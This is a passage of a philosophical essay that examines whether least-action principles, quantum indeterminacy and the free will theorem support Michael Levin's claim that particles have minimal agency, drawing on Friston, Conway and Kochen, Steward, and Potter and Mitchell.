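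The throw is one of the exceptions, since vertical motion near the Earth has the least action over any length of time. For a mass on a spring, this holds only over short times. Suppose a 1 kg mass sits at its resting point on a smooth table, attached to a spring that would make it swing back and forth once every 2 seconds if disturbed. Its action is zero. Over half a second, an imaginary trip 1 metre out and back would have an action of about +3.7, so sitting still has the lower action. Over a second and a half, the same trip has an action of about −2.1, and a trip of 2 metres has about −8.2. Going farther lowers the action without limit, so no path has the least action, but the mass still stays at rest.

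If the mass's goal were to minimise its action, it would succeed over the first half-second and fail over the longer period, while doing the same thing throughout. Gray and Taylor confirm that every real path, and no other, minimises the action over each short interval. But a rule about arbitrarily short intervals only restates the local law of force, and it doesn't involve the distant endpoint that made the principle look purposive.

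### Where the endpoint comes from

Levin and Resnik's reply that a mechanism doesn't rule out a goal is less help here than it was with the thermostat, because the person doing an action calculation has to supply the endpoint, whereas an observer can read a thermostat's setting on its dial. Throws at 10, 11.5 and 16 metres per second put the ball at 0, 3 and 12 metres after two seconds. All three paths have stationary action, so the principle does not determine which throw takes place.

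The two ends of the path also have the same role in the mathematics, and running the flight backwards gives the same action. If the principle showed that the ball was aiming at the catch, it would also show that the ball was aiming at the throw.

The compensation condition gives a more direct test. Suppose something kicks the ball upward at 5 metres per second just as it reaches its peak. It rises to 6.25 metres and starts to fall. At two seconds it is at 5 metres, not 0, and it passes the level of the hand about 0.6 seconds late. A drone with the old endpoint as its goal, the hand at two seconds, could have accelerated downwards at 20 metres per second squared, twice the acceleration due to gravity, and arrived on time. The ball makes no such correction, so it lacks persistence with respect to the catch. It follows a new path of stationary action, from 5 metres at one second to 5 metres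 at two. The path of stationary action from the peak to the old endpoint is a fall from rest, which is not how the kicked ball moves.

If the ball's goal were instead to follow a path of stationary action, wherever it leads, the ball could not fail. A complete description includes the force of the kick in the action, so the path through the kick is stationary too. Since no disturbance can take the ball away from this goal, the ball has nothing to compensate for.

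A more general obstacle is that the principle in this form, as Feynman notes, covers only conservative systems, in which every force comes from a potential energy, and so leaves out friction. Friction brings a marble to rest at the bottom of a bowl; without it, the marble would roll from side to side for ever. By Liouville's theorem, a standard result in mechanics, a set of possible states of a conservative system keeps the same volume, measured over positions and momenta together, as the system evolves. Such a system can pass through a small set of target states, but it cannot gather a larger volume of starting states into that set and hold them there. Feynman adds that friction does not exist at the deepest level of physics and appears only when we ignore the microscopic details. So the marble settles only by passing its energy to the many particles around it. A lone particle has no such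 surroundings, so it is a worse candidate for compensation than the marble.

Georgiev and Georgiev try to add what is missing. In their account, the parts of an organised system push against their constraints and so rearrange them until the parts' total action is as small as possible. A closed system can reach this state, while an open one keeps approaching it. If they could establish this, it would be a case of compensation. But the principle of least action compares a real path with imaginary ones over the same period, so it doesn't imply that a system's later motions will have less action than its earlier ones. They report no experiment and concede that almost nothing in the area has been worked out.

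### Adding up all the paths

Quantum mechanics gives Levin better support, because there the paths not taken affect what happens. Feynman's thesis *The Principle of Least Action in Quantum Mechanics*, which Levin cites, was written in 1942 and published in 2005. It bases a new formulation of quantum theory on the action. To find the probability that a particle goes from one point to another, one gives every path between them an arrow of the same length, at an angle equal to the path's action S divided by ħ. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One then adds the arrows and squares the length of the result.

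Most of the arrows cancel, because even slightly different paths usually have arrows at very different angles. Around a path of stationary action, neighbouring paths have nearly the same action, so their arrows line up and add. For the 1 kg ball, the arrow for a path that peaks only 10⁻¹⁷ metres too high, far less than the width of a proton, is more than a radian out of line. For an electron on the same two-second flight, with only gravity acting on it, the peak can be about 9 millimetres off before the arrow is one radian out of line. This is why a ball appears to follow a single path, while an electron often does not.

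In the lecture, Feynman says that the particle "smells" the neighbouring paths and chooses among them. He has a physical reason for saying this. When obstacles block some of the paths open to light, the light spreads out (diffraction), so the other paths are more than a device for calculating.

Even so, nothing in the sum over paths corresponds to choosing. Every path contributes an arrow of the same length, and the classical path stands out only because the arrows for nearby paths point in nearly the same direction. The physicist still supplies the endpoint and can repeat the sum for any other. Feynman also mentions that quantum mechanics already had a formulation as a differential equation, so it too can be described moment by moment. To get a goal from the sum, Levin would have to add an outcome that the particle still tends to reach after being pushed off course.

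The thesis grew out of a theory in which the future affects the present. Feynman and his adviser, John Wheeler, proposed that electric charges act on one another through waves, half of which travel backwards in time. In one of Feynman's illustrations, a particle interacts with itself by way of a mirror, and the force on it depends partly on how it will be moving later, by the time light could have gone to the mirror and back. The usual moment-by-moment equations are not available for such a system, so the objection from local forces is much weaker here. But this influence from the future doesn't give the particle a goal, because the later motion affects the earlier motion whatever it happens to be, and the particle doesn't work to reach any particular later state. Feynman later gave up the theory's assumption that electrons act only on other electrons, and wrote to Wheeler in 1951 that they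 had "guessed wrong in 1941".

### Final causes and dispositions

Some philosophers have accepted both kinds of explanation. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Leibniz, who held that every fact can be explained in two ways, through the efficient causes that bring it about and through final causes. He added that final causes help people make predictions in optics that would otherwise be hard to make.

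Levin judges talk of goals by its usefulness. Physicists use action principles widely, from electrodynamics to relativity, but they use them as rules for comparing paths, and these rules work just as well if nobody calls the endpoint a goal. A defender of final causes would need to name an end that explains a ball's path better than its launch speed does. Leibniz and Maupertuis found purpose in God's design of the laws, but that would be God's purpose rather than the ball's.

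*A Sharper Image* (2020) draws a different parallel, between the law of refraction and Sommerhoff's account of goal-directed action. Sommerhoff required that at some moment a feature of the action stand in a definite relation to a feature of the environment, without which the goal would not come about. The law of refraction has the same form, since a ray of light reaches a given point under water only if it bends at the surface by an angle that depends on the speed of light in water. However, Sommerhoff offered this only as a necessary condition, so a ray of light can meet it without being goal-directed.

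A modern alternative is to treat least action as a disposition, like fragility. The philosopher Joel Katzav objected in 2004 that the principle compares the real path with others the system might have taken, but if a thing's dispositions fix how it moves, it could not have taken the others in those circumstances. Brian Ellis, who defends dispositions, replied that the principle describes the nature of the world as a whole. If he is right, it is even harder to see how it could give a goal to a single electron. Even if each particle is disposed to follow paths of stationary action, this need not be a goal, since salt is disposed to dissolve and dissolving is not its goal. A goal would require a disposition to reach a particular outcome by whatever route was open, which the kicked ball lacks.

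### Friston's particles

Friston's account comes closer to supplying one. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Karl Friston and colleagues, 2023) defines a "particle" as anything with a boundary between its internal states and its surroundings, such as a cell or a whole animal. The boundary has sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings. The action of a path measures how improbable the path is, given where the particle starts. The path of least action is then the most probable one, which the particle would follow without random disturbances.

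This action does not need a fixed endpoint. If a thing keeps its organisation for some time, its most probable path after a disturbance tends to lead back to the states it usually occupies, as a mammal's body temperature returns to about 37 degrees. Friston's theory describes such a thing as if it expected to be in those states and acted to avoid surprises. Levin applies the same approach to flatworms and suggests treating overall tissue stress as the quantity that falls while a fragment regrows its missing parts.

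But the two principles use "action" in different senses. The ball's action is energy multiplied by time, and Friston's is a measure of improbability, so we can't infer from electrons obeying the first principle that they behave like cells under the second. The equilibrium problem also applies here, because a marble in a gently shaken bowl most probably goes back to the bottom. Friston and colleagues distinguish inert particles from active ones, and ordinary particles from "strange" ones. They attribute what they call apparent autonomy or agency only to the strange ones, which can be described as inferring their own actions. To extend this to an electron, Levin would have to find internal and active states in something that, as far as physicists know, has no parts.

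Another of Levin's suggestions in the same paper fits least action better. He writes that larger agents reshape the options open to their parts, so that the parts bring about the larger agent's goals merely by minimising energy. A juggler does something similar with a ball. If the juggler throws it up at 10 metres per second, gravity returns it to hand height two seconds later. Catching the ball is the juggler's goal, and if someone knocks the ball off course, it is the juggler who has to move to catch it.

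## Behaviour not fixed by local causes: the second condition

Even if a particle has no goal, it could still meet Levin's second condition for minimal agency, "not being fully constrained by local forces". For particles, he supports this only with the phrase "quantum indeterminacy". But the condition can mean at least five things, most of which have nothing to do with quantum theory.

### Five things the phrase can mean

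Saying that local causes don't fix a system's behaviour can mean that the laws of nature leave the outcome open. When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, it has an even chance of passing through or bouncing off. In the standard version of quantum theory, nothing about the photon, the mirror or the rest of the world determines which it will do.

The condition can also mean that distant causes contribute. Levin describes cells joined by gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. If damage to one cell causes a spike of calcium, the calcium can pass to a neighbour without any marker of its origin, and the neighbour then reacts to an injury that happened to another cell. Each step may still be deterministic.

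Alternatively, behaviour may depend on memory and inner state as well as the present stimulus. The thermostat from the earlier example switches its heater on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last. So the present temperature alone doesn't fix what the thermostat does, but the temperature and this one bit of memory together do.

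An outcome can also be open at a higher level of description even when it is fixed at a lower one. Levin notes that cells with the same voltage across their membranes can contain different mixtures of sodium, potassium and chloride. Suppose the mixtures in two such cells lead to different voltages a minute later. A biologist who records only the voltage will find that the same starting voltage can lead to two different ones, even if the chemistry fixes what each cell does.

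Finally, it may mean only that an observer cannot predict the outcome. Levin mentions the three-body problem, which is to work out how three objects move under one another's gravity. Newton's laws fix the motion, but small errors in measuring the starting positions can grow quickly. If the error grows tenfold every million years, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a good forecast by only three million years.

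The second condition should not require unpredictability, which depends on how well the observer can measure. The orbits of three stars around one another are hard to calculate, but that does not make the stars an agent. Requiring unpredictability would also conflict with Levin's own test, which places a system further along the scale when treating it as having goals makes it easier to predict.

### What Bell's theorem excludes

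In physics, a cause is local if its influence could have reached the effect without travelling faster than light. The calcium that reaches a cell through a gap junction is a local cause, however many cells it has crossed. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that local causes cannot account for everything quantum mechanics predicts.

One version of his argument uses pairs of entangled photons. Two particles are entangled when quantum theory gives a complete state for the pair but not for either particle alone. A source sends one photon of each pair to a filter on the left and the other to a filter far away on the right. After the photons have left the source, the experimenters set each filter at 0, 60 or 120 degrees. For a suitable source, quantum mechanics predicts that when the two angles are the same, either both photons pass or both stop. When the angles differ, the two outcomes match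 in only a quarter of cases.

Suppose nothing at one filter can affect what happens at the other. The photons always match when the angles are the same, and either photon might meet any of the three angles. So each must have left the source with a fixed result for every angle, and the two lists of results must be identical. If the list is "pass at 0, pass at 60, stop at 120", the results agree for one of the three pairs of different angles, 0 and 60. Any other list with mixed results also gives agreement for one pair in three, and a list with three identical results gives agreement for every pair. So whatever mixture of lists the source sends out, the photons should agree in at least a third of cases when the angles differ. Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter, and experiments support this prediction. In 2015, teams in Delft, Vienna and Boulder ran tests of this general kind that closed the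 best-known loopholes at the same time.

Adding chance at each filter doesn't help, because if each photon's behaviour were random and independent of the other's, the two would sometimes differ even when the angles were the same. Later versions of the theorem cover every theory in which the chances at each filter depend only on that filter's setting and on events in its own past.

Bell's theorem therefore counts against local causes, but not against determinism. A deterministic theory can still be right if the setting of one filter can affect the photon at the other. This supports "local" in Levin's phrase better than it supports "indeterminacy". The theorem also applies to pairs of particles. For a single electron, Bell himself gave a simple deterministic model that predicts the right probabilities for any measurement of spin (the electron's intrinsic angular momentum), with no influence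 from a distance.

### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen reached a conclusion that sounds closer to what Levin needs. *The Free Will Theorem* (2006) argues, roughly, that if experimenters have free will, then so do elementary particles. *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008; published in a journal in 2009) proves a stronger version from three assumptions, called SPIN, TWIN and MIN.

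According to SPIN, if an experimenter measures the square of a spin-1 particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, two of the results are always 1 and the other is 0. According to TWIN, physicists can prepare two of these particles so that they give the same result when measured along the same direction. Both follow from quantum mechanics.

MIN concerns two experimenters, A and B, who measure the twinned particles a and b too far apart for light to travel from one measurement to the other. A can freely choose any of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions, B can freely choose any of 33 single directions, and neither particle's response depends on the choice made at the other end. Conway and Kochen use relativity to defend this independence. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which measurement came first, so if B's choice affected particle a, some observers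 would see the effect come before its cause.

The proof also depends on a result that Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. They found 117 directions in space for which it is impossible to assign each direction a 1 or a 0 so that every set of three perpendicular directions has two 1s and a 0. Conway and Kochen use a smaller set of 33 directions, found by the physicist Asher Peres, for which this is also impossible.

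Suppose the past fixes how particle b responds. B might choose any of the 33 directions, so the past must fix a response for each, and by MIN those responses can't depend on what A does. Whichever three directions A measures, TWIN requires the results to match b's responses for the same directions, and SPIN requires them to be two 1s and a 0. The 33 responses would then form the kind of assignment that cannot exist, so the past does not fix the particles' responses.

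Conway and Kochen call a choice free when it is not a function of anything that happened earlier. The particle's response is free in this sense, which doesn't require wanting, deliberating or acting for a reason. *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems* cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that being undetermined is not enough to make an action free. Conway and Kochen also say that, strictly speaking, the response belongs to the universe near the particle, and that twinned particles are only "semi-free" because the pair makes the decision jointly. If so, the theorem doesn't give even this limited kind of freedom to one particle on its own.

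The experimenters' freedom is an assumption that is hard to remove. Conway and Kochen allow a computer program to pick the directions, but admit that a determinist could still say the choice of program was fixed at the beginning of time. *The Free Will Theorem* also contains a version that replaces the experimenters' freedom with an arbitrary initial state. Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, goes further and claims a proof with no free choice at all. A computer works through the 40 sets of three directions in a fixed order, displays what a deterministic theory predicts for each set, and stops at the first impossible prediction. The apparatus then measures the directions in that set and gets a permitted result, so the theory was wrong.

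Nobody chooses anything in this procedure, but the argument still depends on the assumption that the theory gives answers for all 33 directions while the rest of the past stays the same. If the past also fixes which directions the apparatus will measure, measuring others would have required a different past, and the answers for those directions need not be consistent with the answers for the directions actually measured. So a determinist still seems able to reject the proof.

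### Three ways to avoid the conclusion

Whether particles are undetermined therefore depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. In versions of the theory that treat photons as particles, the photon's exact position in the incoming wave determines whether it passes through the half-silvered mirror or bounces off. The theory is deterministic but not local, because the motion of one entangled particle can depend instantly on what happens to another, however far away. It therefore rejects the part of MIN that keeps a particle's response independent of the distant choice. Conway and Kochen conclude that no relativistic version of such a theory can exist. Some defenders of Bohmian mechanics reply that distant events may have a true order that no experiment can detect, but many physicists find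 this too much to accept.

In the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement does not have a single outcome. After the photon reaches the mirror, it has passed through in one branch of the world and bounced off in another, and the state containing both branches evolves deterministically. In the twinned-particle experiment, the results match within each branch. But the argument does not apply, because particle a has no single response that the past could either determine or leave open.

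A superdeterminist denies that the experimenters' choices are independent of the particles. On this view, past events influenced both, so that photons carrying the list "pass, pass, stop" turned up more often when the experimenters were about to choose two angles on which that list disagrees. This could bring the rate of agreement down to a quarter. In 2018 a team on La Palma used the colour of light from distant quasars to set the angles, so any such influence would have had to begin at least 7.8 billion years ago. This result makes superdeterminism look contrived but does not refute it.

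This is awkward for Levin, because he holds that experiments should decide how much agency a system has. For ordinary experiments on particles, Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation give the same predictions as standard quantum theory. If the indeterminacy has to be real, an electron could meet the condition under one interpretation and fail it under another, and no test of prediction and control would show the difference.

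### Freedom for every physical system

Levin gradually relied on these results more openly in his papers with the physicist Chris Fields, some of which came out before Levin's 2022 proposal. In *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021) describe any interaction between two physical systems as an exchange of answers to yes-or-no questions. They assume only that the systems are finite and not entangled with each other. An answer means something to a system only if the system has a reference frame, a physical standard to compare the answer with. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, compares the level of one signalling protein with a baseline, and the result determines whether it swims straight or tumbles. The argument does not use the free will theorem, and the paper cites Kochen and Specker's earlier result only when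 defining a change of context.

Later that year, Fields, Friston, Levin and colleagues added an assumption of free choice in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021). Under this assumption, if two systems are not entangled and nothing in the past has correlated them, the axis along which one measures is independent of the axis the other uses. They argue that if any bounded system has this freedom, quantum theory and relativity together require that all do. But they distinguish "trivial" agents, which are inert, from nontrivial ones, whose internal workings treat different parts of their boundary differently, for example by using one part to observe their surroundings and another to store memories. Inert systems have this freedom too, so the two kinds differ in their internal organisation.

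*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* counts any two separable systems as free agents in a physical sense, because if one system's choice of axis determined the other's, the two would be entangled. "Free" here means uncorrelated with something else, which is true of many pairs of things that nobody would call agents.

In *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, Fields and Levin (2025) take the free will theorem to show that all physical systems are agentic, in the sense that their behaviour is "not, even in principle, predictable from local causal influences". They use "agent" for anything that complies with both the theorem and Friston's free energy principle, which holds that a system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were predicting them. This definition looks like a more technical version of Levin's two marks from 2022.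 Fields and Levin call electrons and rocks "negligibly cognitive", which puts them very low on the scale but not necessarily at zero.

The theorem does not support a claim this broad. The 2009 version still assumes free experimenters in its MIN axiom, although Fields and Levin write that it replaced the original "if experimenters are free, then particles are free" with something stronger. It also covers only particular measurements on twinned spin 1 particles. To extend the result to every physical system, Fields and Levin follow the physicists John Wheeler and Christopher Fuchs in interpreting quantum theory as a whole in terms of agents, an interpretation that a Bohmian would reject.

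Entanglement raises a further difficulty. Fields and Levin hold that two systems are free to respond independently if they are not entangled. But the particles that Conway and Kochen call free are entangled with each other until someone measures them. Particle a is therefore not separable from a world that contains particle b, so it isn't clear that a would count as an agent when the theorem applies to it.

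### An atom that controls nothing

But if the standard interpretation is right and quantum events really are undetermined, the condition looks too weak. Fluorine-18, a radioactive isotope used in hospital scans, has a half-life of about 110 minutes, so any one atom has an even chance of decaying in the next 110 minutes, however old it is. On the standard interpretation, nothing inside or outside the atom determines when it decays.

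The timing of the decay is as undetermined as anything in nature, but the atom cannot hasten or delay it, and no state of the atom depends on the decay happening at the right time. Levin writes elsewhere in his paper that particles have a minimal degree of "internal self-determination". This does not follow from indeterminacy, because neither the atom nor its surroundings determine when it decays.

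Fields and Levin anticipate the complaint that this is mere randomness. They answer that randomness already gives a system a degree of autonomy, which is the minimum for a place on the spectrum of agency, and that evolution or engineering can scale it up. The thermostat can be used to test this answer. Suppose an engineer disconnects the sensor and lets radioactive decays switch the 4,000-watt heater on and off at random, so that it averages the 1,500 watts needed to keep the room at 20 degrees with the window shut. When someone opens the window, the average temperature falls to 12.5 degrees, just as it did with the heater that never switched off. The device is less determined than before, but it can no longer correct for changes in the room, which was the one ability that made it a candidate for agency.

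The engineer could instead keep the sensor and use a speck of radioactive material to delay each switch by a random fraction of a second. The room would still stay close to 20 degrees whether the window was open or shut. This thermostat meets both of Levin's conditions, while the ordinary one, if it is deterministic, meets only the first. If something is an agent exactly when it meets both conditions, adding the delay turns the thermostat into an agent. That is hard to believe, since the delay does not help the thermostat control the temperature.

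Conway and Kochen instead reply that the particles' freedom isn't randomness. If it were, they argue, someone could have drawn up a list of all the random numbers in advance and given it to the particles. The particles' responses would then be a function of the past and the list, which the theorem rules out. They use this argument against theories in which quantum states collapse at random, including one by the physicist Roderich Tumulka. Tumulka objects that in his theory the chances of each outcome depend on the experimenters' settings, so nobody could draw up the list before the experimenters had chosen them. If he is right, the argument excludes only randomness that is local to each particle, which Bell's theorem had already excluded.

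Kochen also accepts that tossing a coin to choose a course of action does nothing to establish free will, and appeals instead to the correlations between particles. Quantum correlations are stranger than coin tosses, but they do not give either particle any control. B's results, taken alone, look the same whatever A measures, so the correlation cannot be used from either end to send a message or bring about a chosen result. The fluorine atom also decays unpredictably without an entangled partner.

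Other researchers give indeterminacy a more modest role. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) include it among eight conditions that a system must meet to some degree before it can cause its own actions. The others include keeping itself apart from its surroundings, being active without a stimulus, and carrying the effects of its history. In *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, Briegel and Müller (2015) use a model of an artificial agent to argue that a system with a sufficiently complex memory can make meaningful use of undetermined events. In both accounts, chance matters because it occurs in a system with these other features, which the fluorine atom lacks. Experiments will have to settle whether bacteria and flies use chance in this way. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent must have been able to act otherwise.

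### A condition that could mark an agent

If indeterminacy is too weak, the readings about distant causes and inner state are the most promising. They fit both Levin's remark about memory and expectation in larger agents and what biologists find in organisms. Potter and Mitchell describe how a receptor in a cell's membrane changes shape when a chemical binds to it from outside. The chemical doesn't enter the cell, and what the cell does next depends partly on the state it is already in. They also report that, in brain scans, task-specific activity is typically only 1 or 2 per cent of the background activity in the same region. On their account, a stimulus adjusts what the brain was already doing.

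This condition does not require an undetermined world. It does require more than an inner state, since otherwise a ball would qualify, because its flight depends on its current speed as well as the force acting on it. A stricter version would require the system to keep some trace of past or distant events and use it to steer towards a goal. The thermostat barely passes, because its one bit of memory stops the heater from switching on and off continually around 20 degrees, which helps it hold the temperature without wearing out the switch. An animal that remembers where it found food last week passes far more easily.

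Particles have something that looks like a trace of the past. If a physicist measures an electron's spin along the vertical axis and gets "up", a second measurement along the same axis will also give "up", as long as nothing disturbs the electron in between. The second result depends on the electron's history as well as on the apparatus, so in a loose sense the electron has one bit of memory, like the thermostat. But nothing in the electron compares that bit with anything or uses it to correct its course. An engineer can build a computer memory out of electron spins, but then the computer uses the record, not the electrons.

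The fluorine atom's decay lacks even this, because the atom's chance of decaying in the next hour is the same whatever has happened to it before. Distant causes do not bring particles closer to agency either. On the Bohmian view, a distant measurement can affect an entangled electron, but the electron cannot use that influence as a cell uses a signal from its neighbours.

Describing the openness at a higher level does not work for an electron either, because as far as physicists know, an electron has no parts whose arrangement could settle what its larger-scale state leaves open. In Bohmian mechanics, its exact position plays a similar role, since electrons with the same wave can end up in different places. But the electron's openness is then a limit on what physicists can know about it, much like the limit on forecasting the paths of three orbiting stars.

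Levin relies on two different properties when he uses this condition to put particles and people on one scale. A particle's behaviour may be undetermined, whereas a person's behaviour is not controlled by the immediate surroundings because memories, expectations and much else also help determine it. Levin says that biological organisation amplifies the indeterminate action of particles, but amplifying indeterminacy does not produce the second property. A Geiger counter also amplifies it, by turning the decay of one atom into an audible click.

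## Whether an agent must be able to act otherwise

An atom that decays at random is not an agent, so indeterminacy is not enough for agency. It may still be necessary. The philosopher Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that it is, because nothing can act when the past already fixes what it will do. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the whole world at one time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Philosophers who think determinism would rule out freedom have mostly had human moral choices in mind. Steward thinks it would rule out agency itself, in animals as well as people, and calls her view Agency Incompatibilism.

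### Settling what was open

Eagle's *AJP Book Note* reproduces the main steps of her argument. If determinism holds everywhere, the future is not open. But if any animals move themselves, the future is open. Some animals do move themselves, so determinism does not hold everywhere.

The second premise is the controversial one. Steward supports it by saying that to act is to settle something, such as whether and when a leg moves. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, states more precisely what she seems to mean. An action at time t settles whether p is true if, given the laws of nature, the action guarantees p or guarantees not-p, and nothing before t guaranteed either. If determinism is true, conditions long before animals existed guaranteed every movement that any animal would ever make. No action could then settle anything, so if acting requires settling, there would be no actions.

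In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2014), Steward explains why she thinks acting requires settling. When a brick breaks a window, earlier events explain the break, such as someone throwing the brick. Earlier events also influence an animal, but she holds that the animal itself has to turn that influence into movement and has discretion over the details. If earlier events wholly caused the animal to move as it did, they would be the real source of the movement. Her account covers not only deliberate choices but also the many things people do from habit or without noticing, and Clarke reports that she counts cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms as agents.

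She requires only that the particular action might not have occurred. Someone with overwhelming reasons to do A need not have been able to do B instead, and it may even have been inevitable that they would do something of kind A during that period. A thirsty cow could be certain to drink within the hour, as long as nothing guaranteed that particular act of drinking.

This limited requirement helps Steward answer a well-known kind of counterexample, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose a neuroscientist has put a device in Jones's brain that will make Jones vote for a certain candidate if Jones shows any sign of choosing differently. Jones votes for that candidate anyway, and the device never operates. Jones seems to have acted freely despite having no alternative. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward (2022) replies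 that using the power of agency always implies that one could have done otherwise. On her limited requirement, this is plausible even for Jones. If the device had taken over, the vote would not have been Jones's action, so the action Jones did perform might not have occurred.

But such a limited requirement is easy to meet. The thermostat with a speck of radioactive material to delay its switching meets it, since nothing guaranteed that the heater would come on when it did. Clarke notes that Steward also allows an atom's spontaneous emission of a particle to settle matters, though Steward does not conclude that atoms are agents. Chance among the smallest parts removes the threat to agency that the past fixes the present, but an animal's parts could still fix everything the whole animal does, which would also threaten agency. Steward thinks an agent must also, as a whole, be able to affect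 its own parts, which philosophers call top-down causation, and she admits that her account of this is unfinished. So even if she is right that agents need indeterminacy, the indeterminacy of particles does not count toward their being agents.

### Whether the concept of agency includes openness

Clarke objects that "settle" also has an ordinary sense that is compatible with determinism. Someone who reads about the Kennedy assassination and finally decides that Oswald acted alone has settled what to believe, even if conditions at the beginning of the world guaranteed that conclusion. The phrase "up to you" is similar. When a professor tells a student that the choice of courses is up to her, the professor means that the rules neither require nor forbid that choice, and is not denying determinism.

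Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, concedes that her wording does not exclude the other sense. But she says that only empirical work can show which sense belongs to our concept of agency, and she looks for the answer partly in developmental psychology. In her view, the way infants process animal movement develops into a concept with four features. An agent can move its body, is a centre of some form of subjectivity, and has at least simple states such as wanting or perceiving. The fourth and controversial feature is that an agent settles some of its own movements, which are therefore not just the inevitable result of what went before.

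If so, telling people that a system is deterministic should make them less willing to treat it as an agent. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports three online experiments that tested something close to this. Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person and fits easily into human society. Some read that its mechanisms are deterministic, so that it would behave in exactly the same way each time it received exactly the same inputs. Others read that its mechanisms are indeterministic, so that it could behave differently given the same inputs. Participants then rated their agreement that the machine probably has a conscious mental life, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

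| Experiment | Mean rating, deterministic | Mean rating, indeterministic | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.54 | 4.17 | 19.7% |
| Second | 2.71 | 3.98 | 12.5% |
| Third | 3.08 | 3.71 | 2.8% |

The first experiment's statement mentioned conscious decisions as well as seeing colours and feeling emotions. Björnsson and Shepherd removed the mention of decisions in the second experiment, which had 79 participants, in case people were responding to that word. The difference remained, but it was much smaller in the third experiment, where 152 people read one of these two descriptions, though still statistically significant (p = 0.039).

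The first and third experiments also compared a machine whose behaviour scientists could predict, and so control, with one whose behaviour they could not. This made no significant difference to ratings of consciousness in either experiment (3.22 against 3.72 in the first, and 3.56 against 3.38 in the third). Determinism therefore seems to have mattered to people for some reason other than predictability.

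Participants in the third experiment also answered more direct questions about agency. Agreement that the machine deliberates and makes choices averaged 2.33 for the deterministic machine and 4.06 for the indeterministic one. For free will, the averages were 1.96 and 3.38. The statement closest to the pursuit of goals, that the machine's behaviour can be explained by what it wants and its beliefs about how to get it, averaged 2.54 and 3.66. Björnsson and Shepherd compared statistical models of how the answers might affect one another, and found some evidence that determinism lowered ratings of agency, which in turn lowered ratings of consciousness. They caution that the statements were complicated and that the answers may all have reflected a single general impression.

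These results give Steward some support, but the descriptions may have suggested more than determinism. A deterministic machine with a memory can respond differently when the same input comes again, because the first occasion has changed its internal state. Someone who reads that a machine does "the exact same" thing every time may picture a rigid device that never learns. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that the deterministic machine may have seemed simplistic. The experiments also had no version that left out the question of determinism, so they can't show whether determinism lowered the ratings or indeterminism raised them. Even the indeterministic machine's average ratings were close to the neutral point of 4 or below it.

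Better experiments could establish what people's concept of agency contains, but not whether anything has agency in that sense. Eagle compares the concept of agency to that of a well-adapted animal, which once included the idea of a designer. When biologists found that adaptation needed no designer, people went on calling animals well adapted, and were right to. Eagle argues that we would likewise still describe animals as agents if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every fundamental constituent of animals' bodies.

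### Room for the organism as a cause

Potter and Mitchell defend an indeterminacy condition without relying on the everyday concept. Their eight criteria for when an organism as a whole causes what it does, all of which come in degrees, are:

- thermodynamic autonomy, which means staying out of equilibrium with the surroundings behind a boundary
- persistence over time
- activity that starts from within
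- integration of the parts
- indeterminacy at the lowest physical level
- multiple realisability, which means that different arrangements of the parts can amount to the same larger pattern
- historicity, the shaping of the system by evolution and learning
- normativity, which means that things can be good or bad for the organism as a whole

Each criterion rules out attributing an organism's behavior to something other than the whole organism, such as its surroundings or a single part. Organisms are active even without a stimulus, so their surroundings do not cause everything they do. In a bacterium, a well-understood chemical pathway runs from the receptors to the flagellum, but the state of the cell's metabolism changes how that pathway responds, so the pathway alone does not determine how the bacterium swims.

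The philosopher Jaegwon Kim poses the hardest challenge. If the physical state of the smallest parts is enough to bring about what happens next, the organism as a whole seems to cause nothing. Potter and Mitchell answer that this state is not enough, because quantum theory gives only probabilities for the next one. This leaves room for larger patterns to influence what happens, though only in systems that selection and learning have organised to use this indeterminacy. They therefore call indeterminacy necessary but not sufficient.

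They also use multiple realisability against Kim. Many neurons fire when enough signals reach them within a short time, whatever the exact timing of each signal. Suppose a pattern of signals, A, makes a neuron fire, and two detailed arrangements, A′ and A″, both count as A. The neuron still fires if we replace A′ with A″, but it may not if we replace A with a different pattern, B. So the firing depends on the pattern, not on which detailed arrangement realises it.

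This argument works just as well in a deterministic world. If a neuron fires whenever ten signals arrive within 20 milliseconds, their exact timing within that window doesn't affect whether it fires, even if the past fixed when each signal arrived. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, makes a similar point against Steward. When Jane takes a beer from the fridge, the earlier state of her neurons may guarantee that she does, given the laws of nature, but it doesn't follow that her neurons are the only cause. Beebee cites the philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies, who argue that in some cases the cause is the mental state rather than the physical state underlying it, and this requires no gap in the physical laws.

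Every physical system has the indeterminacy that Potter and Mitchell describe, including rocks and bacteria. The other seven criteria must therefore account for why a bacterium is an agent and a rock is not.

### Whether ends make a measurable difference

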